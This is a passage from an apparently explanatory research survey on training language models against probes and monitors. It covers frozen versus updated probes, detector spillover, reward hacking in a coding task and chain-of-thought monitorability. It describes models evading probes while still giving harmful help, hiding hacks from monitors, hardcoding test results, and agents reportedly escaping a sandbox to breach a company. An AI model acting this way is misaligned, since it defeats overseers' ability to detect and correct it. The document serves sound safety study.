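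The experimenters replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 1" to stop readers from relying on what they already knew. An explanation that revealed which real class each label stood for, but contained no information about how the classifier worked, beat every real explanation method they tested. These readers had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones might behave differently. In Agentic-imodels, a reader has less chance to rely on prior knowledge when the data are invented and the features have names like *x*0. But the copied answers, like the revealed labels, helped the reader pass without explaining the model.

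Switching from one language model to another is only a partial remedy, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

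where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 in Agentic-imodels are between total scores, so they can't show whether the readers agreed because they were right or because they shared mistakes.

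Even a different type of judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with products called decision models and found that the two made many of the same errors. Comparing an equation's outputs with the model's avoids this problem because it involves no judge.

### How far this applies to neural networks

Agentic-imodels shows that an optimiser can raise a readability score by fitting the questions, and that held-out questions can expose this. It does not show how often this happens when developers train neural networks. A coding agent can read a question and write the answer into a description, whereas gradient descent only makes small changes to weights, and most networks have no written description. Language models that state reasons for their answers are a closer parallel. The tabular models are also small enough for a person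 to read their code and find the hidden part, which is rarely possible with a large network.

Relying on one sort of reader is a weakness here too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described what each entry in an autoencoder's dictionary responded to, then used the description to identify text that activated it. The scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. The descriptions of the random networks may well have been accurate, since even a random network preserves some of its input's structure, but the scores could not show that the autoencoder had found anything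 the network had learned.

More text or more dictionary entries would have given the same kind of score. Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over tokens. In the trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which is consistent with more abstract concepts, whereas entries in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth.

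## Experiments that train on some probes and test with others

A developer who trains a language model to lower one probe's score can check the result with another probe. What they can learn from this check depends on where the second probe came from.

### Four detectors to try after training

| Detector | Where it comes from | What a high AUROC after training shows |
|---|---|---|
| The probe used in training | Its score was part of the training signal | It still ranks bad cases above good ones, though its alarm may no longer go off |
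| A held-out probe of the same kind | The developer fitted it on other examples before training and set it aside | The property is still roughly where it was, so training did more than dodge one probe, or did not dodge at all |
| A refitted probe | The developer fits it from scratch on the finished model's activations | Someone with labelled examples can still read the property, even if it has moved |
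| A detector of another kind | It works differently, as an activation oracle does | The property is open to a tool that probably has other weaknesses |

The alarm can fail even when AUROC stays the same, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a probe raises an alarm for scores above zero, and two harmful answers score 1 and 2 while two harmless ones score −1 and −2. If training lowers every score by 3, the harmful answers score −2 and −1 and the harmless ones −4 and −5. The AUROC is 1 before and after training, but the probe now misses both harmful answers.

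Held-out and refitted probes are most informative together. If only the held-out probe fails, the information has moved, but if both fail, this sort of probe can no longer decode it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that refitting doesn't always help. The experimenters trained a language model so that simple probes could decode chosen information from its activations, then trained it for another 2,000 steps without that objective. Even probes refitted at each checkpoint became less accurate during those steps.

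A refitted probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes fitted their training examples almost perfectly, but 426 of them failed on new examples. Testing on new examples catches that problem but can miss others. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes probes that identified which concept each of several fine-tuned models was hiding. Activations from the same models appeared in both the fitting data and the test data, so the probes may have recognised the model rather than the concept.

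### Toxicity in a small model

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared the first three detectors in the table. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training, respond to toxic online comments. A text classifier labelled the responses as toxic or not. Each probe was a logistic regression trained on 500 labelled responses, using the activations at one layer averaged over each response.

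They tried two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict the text of 10,000 comments, with a penalty added to the loss equal to the toxicity probability from a frozen probe. This was meant to let a model learn from toxic text without becoming more toxic. The other method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely and a rejected one less likely. The model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and they used the probe to choose the least toxic as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. A comparison run used the text classifier instead of the probe.

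Wehner and Fritz ran each method with one probe and with an ensemble of ten, each fitted on different comments. They also kept two probes out of training and fitted two new ones afterwards:

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
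| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Compared with fine-tuning with no probe in the loss, fine-tuning on one probe lowered AUROC by 0.032 for the training probe and 0.010 for the held-out probes, but raised it by 0.015 for the refitted probes. With ten probes, AUROC fell by 0.016 for the training probes, 0.014 for the held-out probes and 0.001 for the refitted probes. We would expect this pattern if the model had partly learned to evade the probes in its loss while the information was still there. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the probe's scores fell for toxic and harmless responses alike, so their order hardly changed. But the penalty also had little effect on toxicity, and a penalty that weak puts little pressure on the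 model to evade the probes. The toxicity rate improved from 38% to 35%, a difference of three responses on 100 prompts, and was still higher than the 22% measured before fine-tuning.

DPO reduced toxicity much more, from 23%. Strangely, probes worked better on models trained with a probe's preferences than on the model trained with the text classifier's. The difference was 0.072 for the held-out probes and 0.156 for the refitted ones in the one-probe run. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference learning gives the model an incentive to keep the features that separate preferred from rejected responses, and that a text classifier provides no such incentive. Their explanation is hard to accept because the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the two responses. The probe is used only to rank responses from the original model, so neither version of DPO scores the activations of the model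 being trained.

A more mundane explanation is that the text classifier also supplied the labels for the probes. After a model is trained to satisfy that classifier, its remaining toxic responses may score close to the classifier's cut-off, which would make them hard to separate from the rest with any probe. The result could also be due to chance alone, since Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and call their results noisy.

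The benefit of using an ensemble is similarly uncertain. Going from one probe to ten raised the held-out AUROC from 0.938 to 0.994 with DPO, but lowered it slightly with fine-tuning. The ten probes' weights pointed in different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25 (1 would mean the same direction). Wehner and Fritz take this as a sign that the probes are unlikely to fail together. But the probes shared a layer, a source of comments and a labeller, and probes with different weights can still make the same mistakes. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary when a developer can refit the probes, which is reasonable for toxicity because labelled examples are easy to get.

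### Frozen and continuously updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026), from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, put probes under more pressure by using their scores as the only signal for better behaviour. It also compared frozen probes with probes that continued to train as the model changed.

At each training step the model writes answers to 16 prompts, and the probe scores the activation *h* at each token of those answers:

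*z* = *w* · φ(*h*) + *b*

A positive *z* means that the probe detects harmfulness or dishonesty. For a linear probe φ(*h*) is just *h*, and for a non-linear one it is a small learned transformation. The experimenters also used a "polytope" of 16 non-linear probes, which flags a token if any of the 16 scores it above zero. The loss is

*L* = *L*(probe) + β*L*(KL)

where *L*(probe) is the average over tokens of max(0, 1 + *z*), summed over the probes if there are several. This is a hinge penalty. A token with *z* = 0.5 costs 1.5, one with *z* = −0.4 costs 0.6, and one at −1 or below costs nothing, so training stops pushing once a token is safely on the right side. *L*(KL) measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary instructions have drifted from those of the base model, the model before this training. The weight β was 4 or 16. Gradients passed through the probe into a set of small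 matrices added to the model, while the original weights stayed fixed.

For harmfulness, the team trained Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, whose developers never taught it to refuse, and a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its tendency to refuse removed. They trained the probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset. For dishonesty, the team trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers, with probes fitted on labelled honest and deceptive answers from the Liars' Bench collection.

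A frozen probe kept its first weights throughout. A continuously updated probe went on learning after every step, using the same labelled answers run through the changed model. In a further variant, the team threw the probe away after every step and retrained it from scratch. They then chose the least harmful checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the base model's average score on three tests of general ability. The table gives a language-model judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how much usable harmful help each checkpoint gave on 40 new requests, and the AUROC of a fresh linear probe fitted afterwards:

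| Probe used in training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | Fresh probe, Mistral | Fresh probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Linear, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Linear, continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Linear, retrained | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Polytope, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Polytope, continuously updated | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
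| Polytope, retrained | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

When the probe was frozen, the penalty fell to zero, but the model kept helping with harmful requests. The activations for harmful and benign answers had both shifted in the direction that lowers the probe's score, until the harmful ones crossed its fixed boundary. The two groups were still separate, as in the example with four answers above.

That slide doesn't help the model when the probe is updated, because the next update moves the boundary along with the activations. To keep the penalty low, the model has to produce answers whose activations look like those of benign text, and the easiest way to do this was apparently to write less harmful answers. The direction of the updated probes turned by up to about 90° during training. A probe saved from before training could therefore have become useless, but the study did not test one. Its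 evidence about later inspection comes from refitted probes.

For dishonesty, the study used only updated probes. It measured honesty with 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that elicits a model's beliefs and then pressures it to say something else. The share of answers that did not contradict the model's stated belief rose from 47% to 63% with a linear probe, 70% with the non-linear polytope, and 75% with a polytope of linear probes.

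### Nanda's prediction about refreshed probes

Nanda's worry about methods that keep refitting a probe rested on three guesses he published in February 2026. He expected that after training against a frozen probe, a developer could probably fit a new one that worked. He thought that refitting the probe regularly would probably make the training more effective. He also predicted that continued refitting would eventually make a model hard to probe at all, because the training would then push against readability in general rather than against one probe.

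The harmfulness results fit the first two guesses well but show no sign of the third. Fresh linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.85–0.90 on the models trained against continuously updated probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the base models. For dishonesty they reached 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99. With 250 examples of each class, an AUROC near 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.016, so most of these differences could be noise. Training against a polytope lowered the fresh probe's score in all six harmfulness runs, which may be a real effect, but updating can't be the cause because the frozen polytope lowered the score about as much as the updated one.

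Nanda said "eventually", though, and these runs were short. The harmfulness training lasted at most 50 steps, or 800 answers. The dishonesty training lasted 30 steps, and the checkpoints chosen for the linear probe and the non-linear polytope came from steps 17 and 18. The drift penalty also kept the models close to where they started. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, refitted probes lost accuracy over a run of 2,000 steps, even though the model wasn't being trained against a probe.

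One result slightly supports Nanda's view. When *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fitted a new probe at every layer after every step, readability stayed high in almost every layer, but some later layers became harder to read when the training probe had been retrained from scratch each time. The table doesn't show this because its scores come from the best-performing layer. An auditor can still choose a layer that remains readable, so the loss would matter only if it spread. The study is good evidence that repeatedly refitting the training probe does not quickly make a model unreadable to linear probes. Whether it would do so over thousands of steps is unknown, and the study itself leaves open the effect of stronger optimisation.

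### Models that reinterpreted harmful requests

The harmfulness penalty discourages certain activations but provides no example of a good answer, and the models satisfied it in some odd ways. When the team asked the trained Llama for a tutorial on making a bomb, its answer defined a "bomb" in cooking as an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A model asked how to evade taxes might give tips for reducing them legally.

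At most 1% of the responses at the chosen checkpoints trained with updated probes were explicit refusals. Besides changing the subject in this way, the models wrote answers that looked compliant but contained nothing usable, such as a program that called functions that do not exist. A large share of responses, especially from Mistral, were broken. When asked for a strategy to post fake reviews, one model produced a heading followed by the numbers 1 to 61.

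Some of the fall in harmfulness therefore came from a loss of ability on certain topics. The check on general ability would not detect this loss, because it used school and professional exam questions, arithmetic problems and instruction-following tasks. The dishonesty runs don't have this problem, since their answers stayed coherent and the models challenged false premises or admitted facts that the base model had concealed.

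In one of the recipes, a freshly fitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", although its average over the whole answer was on the benign side. The experimenters take this as evidence that the harmful concept can still be detected when the output is harmless. If so, an auditor could see that the model had registered the dangerous meaning before it wrote about cooking. But the probe may just be reacting to the word. Running it on an answer about bath bombs, written for someone who had asked for them, would help distinguish these explanations.

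### Reading labelled texts and catching the model's own failures

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* concludes that training can improve a model's behaviour without undermining later audits. In the main test, the team ran labelled texts through the trained model, fitted a linear probe on some of them and scored it on the rest. A high AUROC means that the model still represents harmful and harmless texts differently when someone else wrote them. It doesn't show whether the probe will go off when the model itself does something wrong, which is what an auditor usually wants to know.

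The updated probe could do just as well on the labelled texts if the model had learned to disguise only its own harmful answers, because the loss penalises activations only on answers that the model is writing. The loss doesn't discourage the model from representing other people's harmful and harmless texts differently, and the updated probe's boundary depends on that difference.

In the frozen runs, the models had evaded their training probe and were still giving harmful help, yet fresh probes scored 0.85–0.90 on them, the same range as on the models that had improved. A good score for a fresh probe therefore doesn't distinguish a model that changed its behaviour from one that changed only its activations. It does show that an auditor with labelled texts can train a useful probe in either case.

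The team also tried the fresh probes on other data, with 100 examples of each class:

| Property and model | Test data | Base model | After training on a linear probe | After training on a polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, Mistral | Independent | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Harmfulness, Llama | Independent | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Dishonesty, Qwen | Independent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Dishonesty, Qwen | MASK | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

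The independent sets played no part in training or in choosing checkpoints, and the scores on them barely moved, so the property was readable outside the dataset that the probes had learned from. The independent harmfulness set must be easier than the probe's own dataset, however, because Llama's base model scores 0.95 on it and only 0.85 on a sample of the same size from the probe's own dataset. The independent set pairs requests about serious security threats with everyday instructions, so a probe could separate much of it by topic. Topic is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the fresh probes also scored 0.96–0.97 on a set whose benign half included prompts from XSTest, many of which are harmless questions worded to sound dangerous.

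One more set used the prompts from the fine-tuning stage, and the base model wrote the answers for both properties. This is closer to an audit, but the answers still didn't come from the trained model.

MASK comes closest to the failures that matter, and the probes did worst on it. After training, the two Qwen models in the table still contradicted their own beliefs on 30–37% of the pressured prompts. Probes fitted on Liars' Bench separated honest from dishonest MASK examples with an AUROC of only 0.69–0.72. The base model's AUROC was 0.73, so training did little or no damage to detection. The probes were already poor at this task, which their near-perfect scores on Liars' Bench and the independent set did not reveal.

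A more direct test would collect answers from the trained model, have people or a separate judge label them, and count how many harmful ones a probe flags at a threshold chosen in advance. The models trained with updated probes gave so few harmful answers that testing them this way would take many more than 40 requests. The models trained against frozen probes would give plenty of harmful answers, and they are also the ones known to have evaded a probe.

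Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) measured something close to this for false claims. In *Features as Rewards*, they used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct its own factual errors, with probes supplying the reward. They ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model could raise its reward only by changing its text, not its activations. After training, they ran the same probes on the trained model's activations. The probes identified successful corrections about as well as before, though this check used a single random seed.

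The more relevant result comes from a separate pair of probes that monitored the model for false claims and whose scores never entered the reward. One found the factual claims in a text, and the other classified them as true or false, with an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. When Prasad and colleagues ran the pair on the trained model's own writing, 85–88% of the claims they flagged were false, but they caught only 56–61% of the false claims. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the threshold, which the team had not tuned for this purpose, and from mistakes in locating the claims. Finding out whether the training contributed would require the catch rate for the original model's writing at the same threshold.

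## When training against one detector weakens another

A developer who trains a model against one detector will usually want to check it with a detector of a different kind. For example, they might train against a language-model monitor, a second language model that rates how suspicious the first one's text is, and then check the trained model with a probe. In 2026 Aether Research, an AI safety group, tested whether this difference in kind protects the held-out detector from feedback spillover. It often did, but in some pairings the held-out detector became worse at telling cheating from honest work.

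### A coding task that rewards cheating

The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on short programming problems. They used reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward answers more likely. The task score depended only on whether the code passed a public test, so the model could write the expected results into its code instead of solving the problem. The team called this a hack. Models that never hacked reached a task score of only about 60%, so hacking scored higher.

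In outline, the reward was

*R* = *R*(task) − λ*P*

*R*(task) is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails, *P* is the detector's suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Many runs used λ = 1, while others used 0.5 or raised λ steadily from 0 to 1. A further penalty on length slightly favoured hacks because they are short.

The size of λ determines how well a model must disguise a hack for it to score higher than honest work. Suppose the detector gives honest answers a suspicion of 0.1. With λ = 1, a model that honestly solves 60% of the problems gets an average reward of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A hack always passes and gets 1 − *P*, so it scores higher only if its suspicion *P* is below 0.5. With λ = 0.5, honest work gets 0.55 and a hack scores higher whenever *P* is below 0.9, so the model can gain reward from hacks that the detector still rates as very suspicious.

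Four of the six detectors were language-model monitors: a weak one (Haiku 3, AUROC 0.9 on example hacks) and a strong one (Deepseek-chat, 0.99), each in a version given only the answer and a version also given the chain of thought. The other two were linear probes. The team fitted one on human-written honest solutions and hacks for the same problems, and the other was a deception probe from outside the task. Each run trained against one detector and held out the rest, except for control runs, which had no penalty.

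### Probes that read text through a frozen model

The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, not those of the model in training. The team ran the trained model's text through this copy, as Prasad and colleagues did in *Features as Rewards*, and added a follow-up question about whether the answer was a hack. A probe's scores could therefore change only if the text changed. The experiment could not have detected whether the trained model had also begun to store information about deception in a different part of its own activations.

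All six detectors in this design read the same text, so the probes are less different from the monitors than they sound. Any change in the text that lowers a probe's score also reaches the monitors, which affects what can spill over. If the probe read the model's own activations, the model could lower the score by shifting those activations instead, as the models trained against frozen probes at ETH Zurich and Tübingen did, and its text might stay as incriminating as before. A developer who attaches probes to the model itself could therefore see less spillover from probes to monitors than Aether found, and more damage to the probes.

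### Measuring how far apart the scores are

To measure how well a detector distinguishes hacks from honest answers, the team used a statistic from signal detection theory called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = (μ(hack) − μ(honest)) / σ

Each μ is the detector's average suspicion score for one group, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores within a group. A d′ of 2 means the average hack scores two standard deviations above the average honest answer.

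If both groups of scores follow normal distributions with the same σ, d′ can be converted to AUROC. Pick one hack and one honest answer at random. The difference between their scores has a mean of d′σ and a standard deviation of √2σ, so the chance that the hack scores higher is

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the normal cumulative probability. When d′ is 0, AUROC is 0.5.

In one run, the team trained against the weak monitor that saw the chain of thought. The strong monitor that also saw the chain of thought was not used in training, but its d′ still fell from 3.75 to 1.25. The formula AUROC = Φ(d′/√2) converts these to 0.996 and 0.81, which match the reported values of 0.996 and 0.810.

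Most answers in real use are honest, and a developer can't investigate many false alarms, so the detector needs a threshold that flags few honest answers. Under the same assumptions, a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers would have caught 92% of hacks before training but only 14% afterwards, when the AUROC was 0.81.

### When a new threshold is enough

A developer can fix some failures of a held-out detector by changing its threshold, but not others. The team calls a detector *evaded* if it now scores hacks as less suspicious, and *degraded* if it has become worse at separating hacks from honest answers. Either can happen without the other.

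In this invented example, honest answers at first score 0 on average and hacks score 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, so that 1% of honest answers trigger a false alarm.

| What training does to the scores | d′ | Hacks caught, old threshold | False alarms, old threshold | Hacks caught, threshold reset to 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 75% | 1% | 75% |
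| Lowers all scores by 2 | 3 | 9% | almost none | 75% |
| Lowers only the hacks' scores by 2 | 1 | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| Raises only the honest scores by 2 | 1 | 75% | 37% | 9% |

Lowering the threshold restores the detector completely if all the scores have fallen by the same amount, but if the scores for hacks and non-hacks have moved closer together, a lower threshold catches more hacks only by raising more false alarms.

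In the run where the strong monitor's d′ fell to 1.25, the detectors failed in different ways. The weak monitors' average suspicion of hacks fell to about zero, and they could no longer tell hacks from honest answers. The strong monitor that had access to the chain of thought still rated hacks as suspicious, but it rated honest answers as more suspicious than before, probably because the model's honest answers now resembled its hacks. Both probes ended up rating everything as suspicious, with a d′ of about 0.

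One of these failures would be harder for the developer to notice. When a monitor stops raising alarms, its output looks the same as it would if the model were behaving well. A probe that flags every answer is no better at finding hacks, but the constant alarms at least show the developer that something is wrong.

Resetting a threshold requires honest answers written by the trained model, because honest answers from before training may score differently. For programming problems, a developer can identify honest answers by running the code on tests that the model has not seen. Collecting honest answers from a model that may be deceptive is much harder, because someone has to establish which answers are honest without relying on the detector.

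### Which detectors weakened each other

Across the runs, the results depended on which detector the team trained against:

| Trained against | Change in the other detectors' d′, relative to the control runs | Change in how suspicious hacks looked |
|---|---|---|
| A weak monitor | The probes got worse | Hacks also looked less suspicious to the other version of the weak monitor, and slightly less so to the probes |
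| A strong monitor | Most of the others got better | Little change, because the model rarely found a way past the strong monitor |
| A probe | All the language-model monitors got clearly worse, perhaps more so than the other probe | Perhaps a small drop for the weak monitors, but the 90% interval includes zero |

Most detectors got slightly worse even in the control runs, where the team penalised nothing, probably because the model's text changed as it hacked more. The team therefore subtracted the control runs' drop in detector performance from the drop in each of the other runs.

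That correction may be too large in some cases. A model under a penalty has less reason to hack than one without, so its text may drift less. Subtracting the control runs' full drift would then make the other detectors look better than they were. This could explain part of the improvement after training against a strong monitor, where hacking was rarest. The team tried to limit such problems by averaging only over runs in which the model hacked more than 10% of the time at some point. But with a strong monitor, the model took up hacking only when the penalty was very low, so the average covers only those low-penalty runs.

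The strong monitor's resistance is still encouraging. Joshua Clymer, one of the people whose project proposals led to the experiments, suggests that a few small changes to the model's weights can make a good detector only slightly less accurate, so a model that starts to misbehave is penalised before it learns to hide the misbehaviour. In the example with λ = 1, cutting a hack's suspicion from 0.95 to 0.85 still leaves the hack with much less reward than honest work. A weak monitor can be fooled by smaller changes to the weights.

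The team fitted slopes to estimate what would happen if a model did get past a strong monitor. A slope of 1 means that when a hack's suspicion score falls by one unit on the detector used in training, it also falls by one unit on the held-out detector. The slope from strong monitors to weak ones was about 1 or more, which suggests that a hack that got past a strong monitor would get past the weak ones too. This is an extrapolation, because the few hacks that made progress against a strong monitor had often lowered its score only from 1.0 to 0.9. The slope from the weak answer-only monitor to the deception probe was only about 0.11.

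The slopes also tended to be larger for average suspicion than for d′. If this pattern is real, training shifts a held-out detector's scores more often than it destroys the detector's ability to discriminate, and developers can keep many detectors usable by resetting their thresholds. The team is unsure how much weight to give this result.

These results come from one starting model, trained a few dozen times in one environment. Many of the error bars are wide, and some held-out detectors got worse by more than the detector used in training did, which the team cannot explain. The experiments are good evidence that training against one detector can weaken a different kind of detector, but poor evidence of how large the effect is for any given pair or whether the same pairs would weaken each other in another model.

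The experiments also show how hard it is to apply the rule that developers should validate with signals uncorrelated with those they train on. Before running them, the team could not have predicted whether training against monitors would help or harm the probes, or vice versa. The team recommends that a developer have a specific reason, from theory or experiment, to expect a held-out detector to keep working after training. One way to get such a reason is to repeat the planned training on a smaller model, encourage it to misbehave, and count how often the held-out detector misses the misbehavior. Without such a measurement, a developer doesn't know how often bad models pass the detector after spillover, so can't tell how much a pass should raise the odds that a model is good.

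The detectors that got worse usually did so gradually. A developer who checks them several times during a run could therefore stop training before the detectors fail, as long as the developer does not also use those readings to adjust the training.

### An objective without a detector

Training can also make detectors work better, even when none of them supplies the reward. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. They measure this as mutual information:

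*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains after a reader sees the chain of thought *C*. The objective requires no labels or monitor, so every monitor and probe remains held out.

They tried it on three model organisms whose chains of thought had become harder to monitor because of training to shorten the reasoning, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitoring improved in all three. In models without this damage, both monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe responses.

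This makes it less likely that the training merely fitted one detector, since the training targeted none. But a chain of thought can predict an answer very well without revealing the model's reasons for giving it. For example, a plan to write a particular piece of code predicts that code very well even if the plan omits why the model chose that code. Tests with unsafe responses partly address this worry, and a planted motive would test it more directly.

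### What developers keep out of training

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argue that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

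The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports a guideline that directly concerns held-out detectors, which is that the automated graders that score a model's work during training should not see its chain of thought. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises an earlier OpenAI experiment that shows why. OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks with a monitor that looked for hacks in its chain of thought, and the model learned to hack without making it obvious there.

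Hiding the chain of thought from graders removes the direct pressure on it, but training can still weaken a monitor that uses it. In Aether's experiments, training against the weak monitor that was given only answers also made hacks harder to detect with the version that was given the reasoning too. Both versions were given the answer, so the reasoning may not have changed, but a developer relying on the second monitor would have caught fewer hacks either way. OpenAI's guidelines advise tuning graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments, which makes the grader a detector used in training. If Aether's results carry over, the quality of that grader matters a great deal, because training against weak monitors damaged the probes while training against strong ones did not.

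OpenAI monitors its training runs with the same two kinds of detector. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, activation probes first look for suspicious patterns, then reviewer models examine the reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in. OpenAI tested the system by replaying its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

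The replay is useful evidence that the system can catch behaviour like July's, but it can't show how well the detectors would work on a later model whose training had changed its text or activations. Monitoring during training also makes it harder to keep a detector held out, because an alarm may lead staff to repair a grader and resume the run.

A detector can also weaken when nobody trains against any detector, as happened in Aether's control runs. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI by indirectly measuring how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control the contents of its chain of thought. Better text prediction in the base model and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated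 data could increase control. They call the measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

Released models fit that forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability, with tests under ordinary and adversarial conditions and an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. In one of the results, reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time when asked to modify reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was looking into alternatives, including activation monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

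In November OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Repeated checks could catch a gradual decline. But a company's policy is weaker evidence than a record of what its graders and staff actually used, as Anthropic showed when it accidentally exposed chains of thought to its training signal. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the same problem for the alignment benchmarks that companies report, because it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

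Outside assessors may soon be able to check some of these records. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November 2026. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, is to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will assess, among other claims, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. Its access is to include training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and records of interventions in training. Assessors need this sort of evidence to establish that a detector was held out. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

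Goodfire, another of the four, will analyse the models' internals with its own platform, and its main tasks include monitoring and debugging training runs. This work could make the runs safer, but any tool that leads OpenAI to change a run is no longer held out.

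## Weight-sparse transformers: a smaller circuit may not be a true one

Training a weight-sparse transformer forces most of its weights to zero. The training uses no probe or monitor, so the model has no detector to evade. Researchers then judge the result by circuit size, but the search that finds each circuit looks for small ones, so a small circuit may be due to the model or to the search.

### Training the model and searching it

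Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models, similar in design to GPT-2, to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In most runs, they gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. The sparsest models ended with about 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at most points in the network.

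They then wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit here consists of nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, or one entry of a vector that an attention or feed-forward step reads, writes or computes along the way. An edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes.

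The search, which the team calls pruning, gives every node a switch. If the switch is off, the node's activation stays frozen at its average over the training data. The search adjusts the switches to minimise

*L*(search) = *L*(task) + *c* × (number of nodes switched on)

where *c* sets the price of a node. The team then picks the number of nodes that brings the task loss to 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They retuned the search for each model and task, with 256 pruning runs each time.

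So training constrains the weights without measuring any circuit, while pruning rewards small circuits directly and doesn't change the weights. The two steps aren't fully separate, because the team also used circuit size when choosing how to train. For example, they found a bug in their schedule for making the weights sparse, but kept it because fixing it seemed to make both text prediction and interpretability slightly worse.

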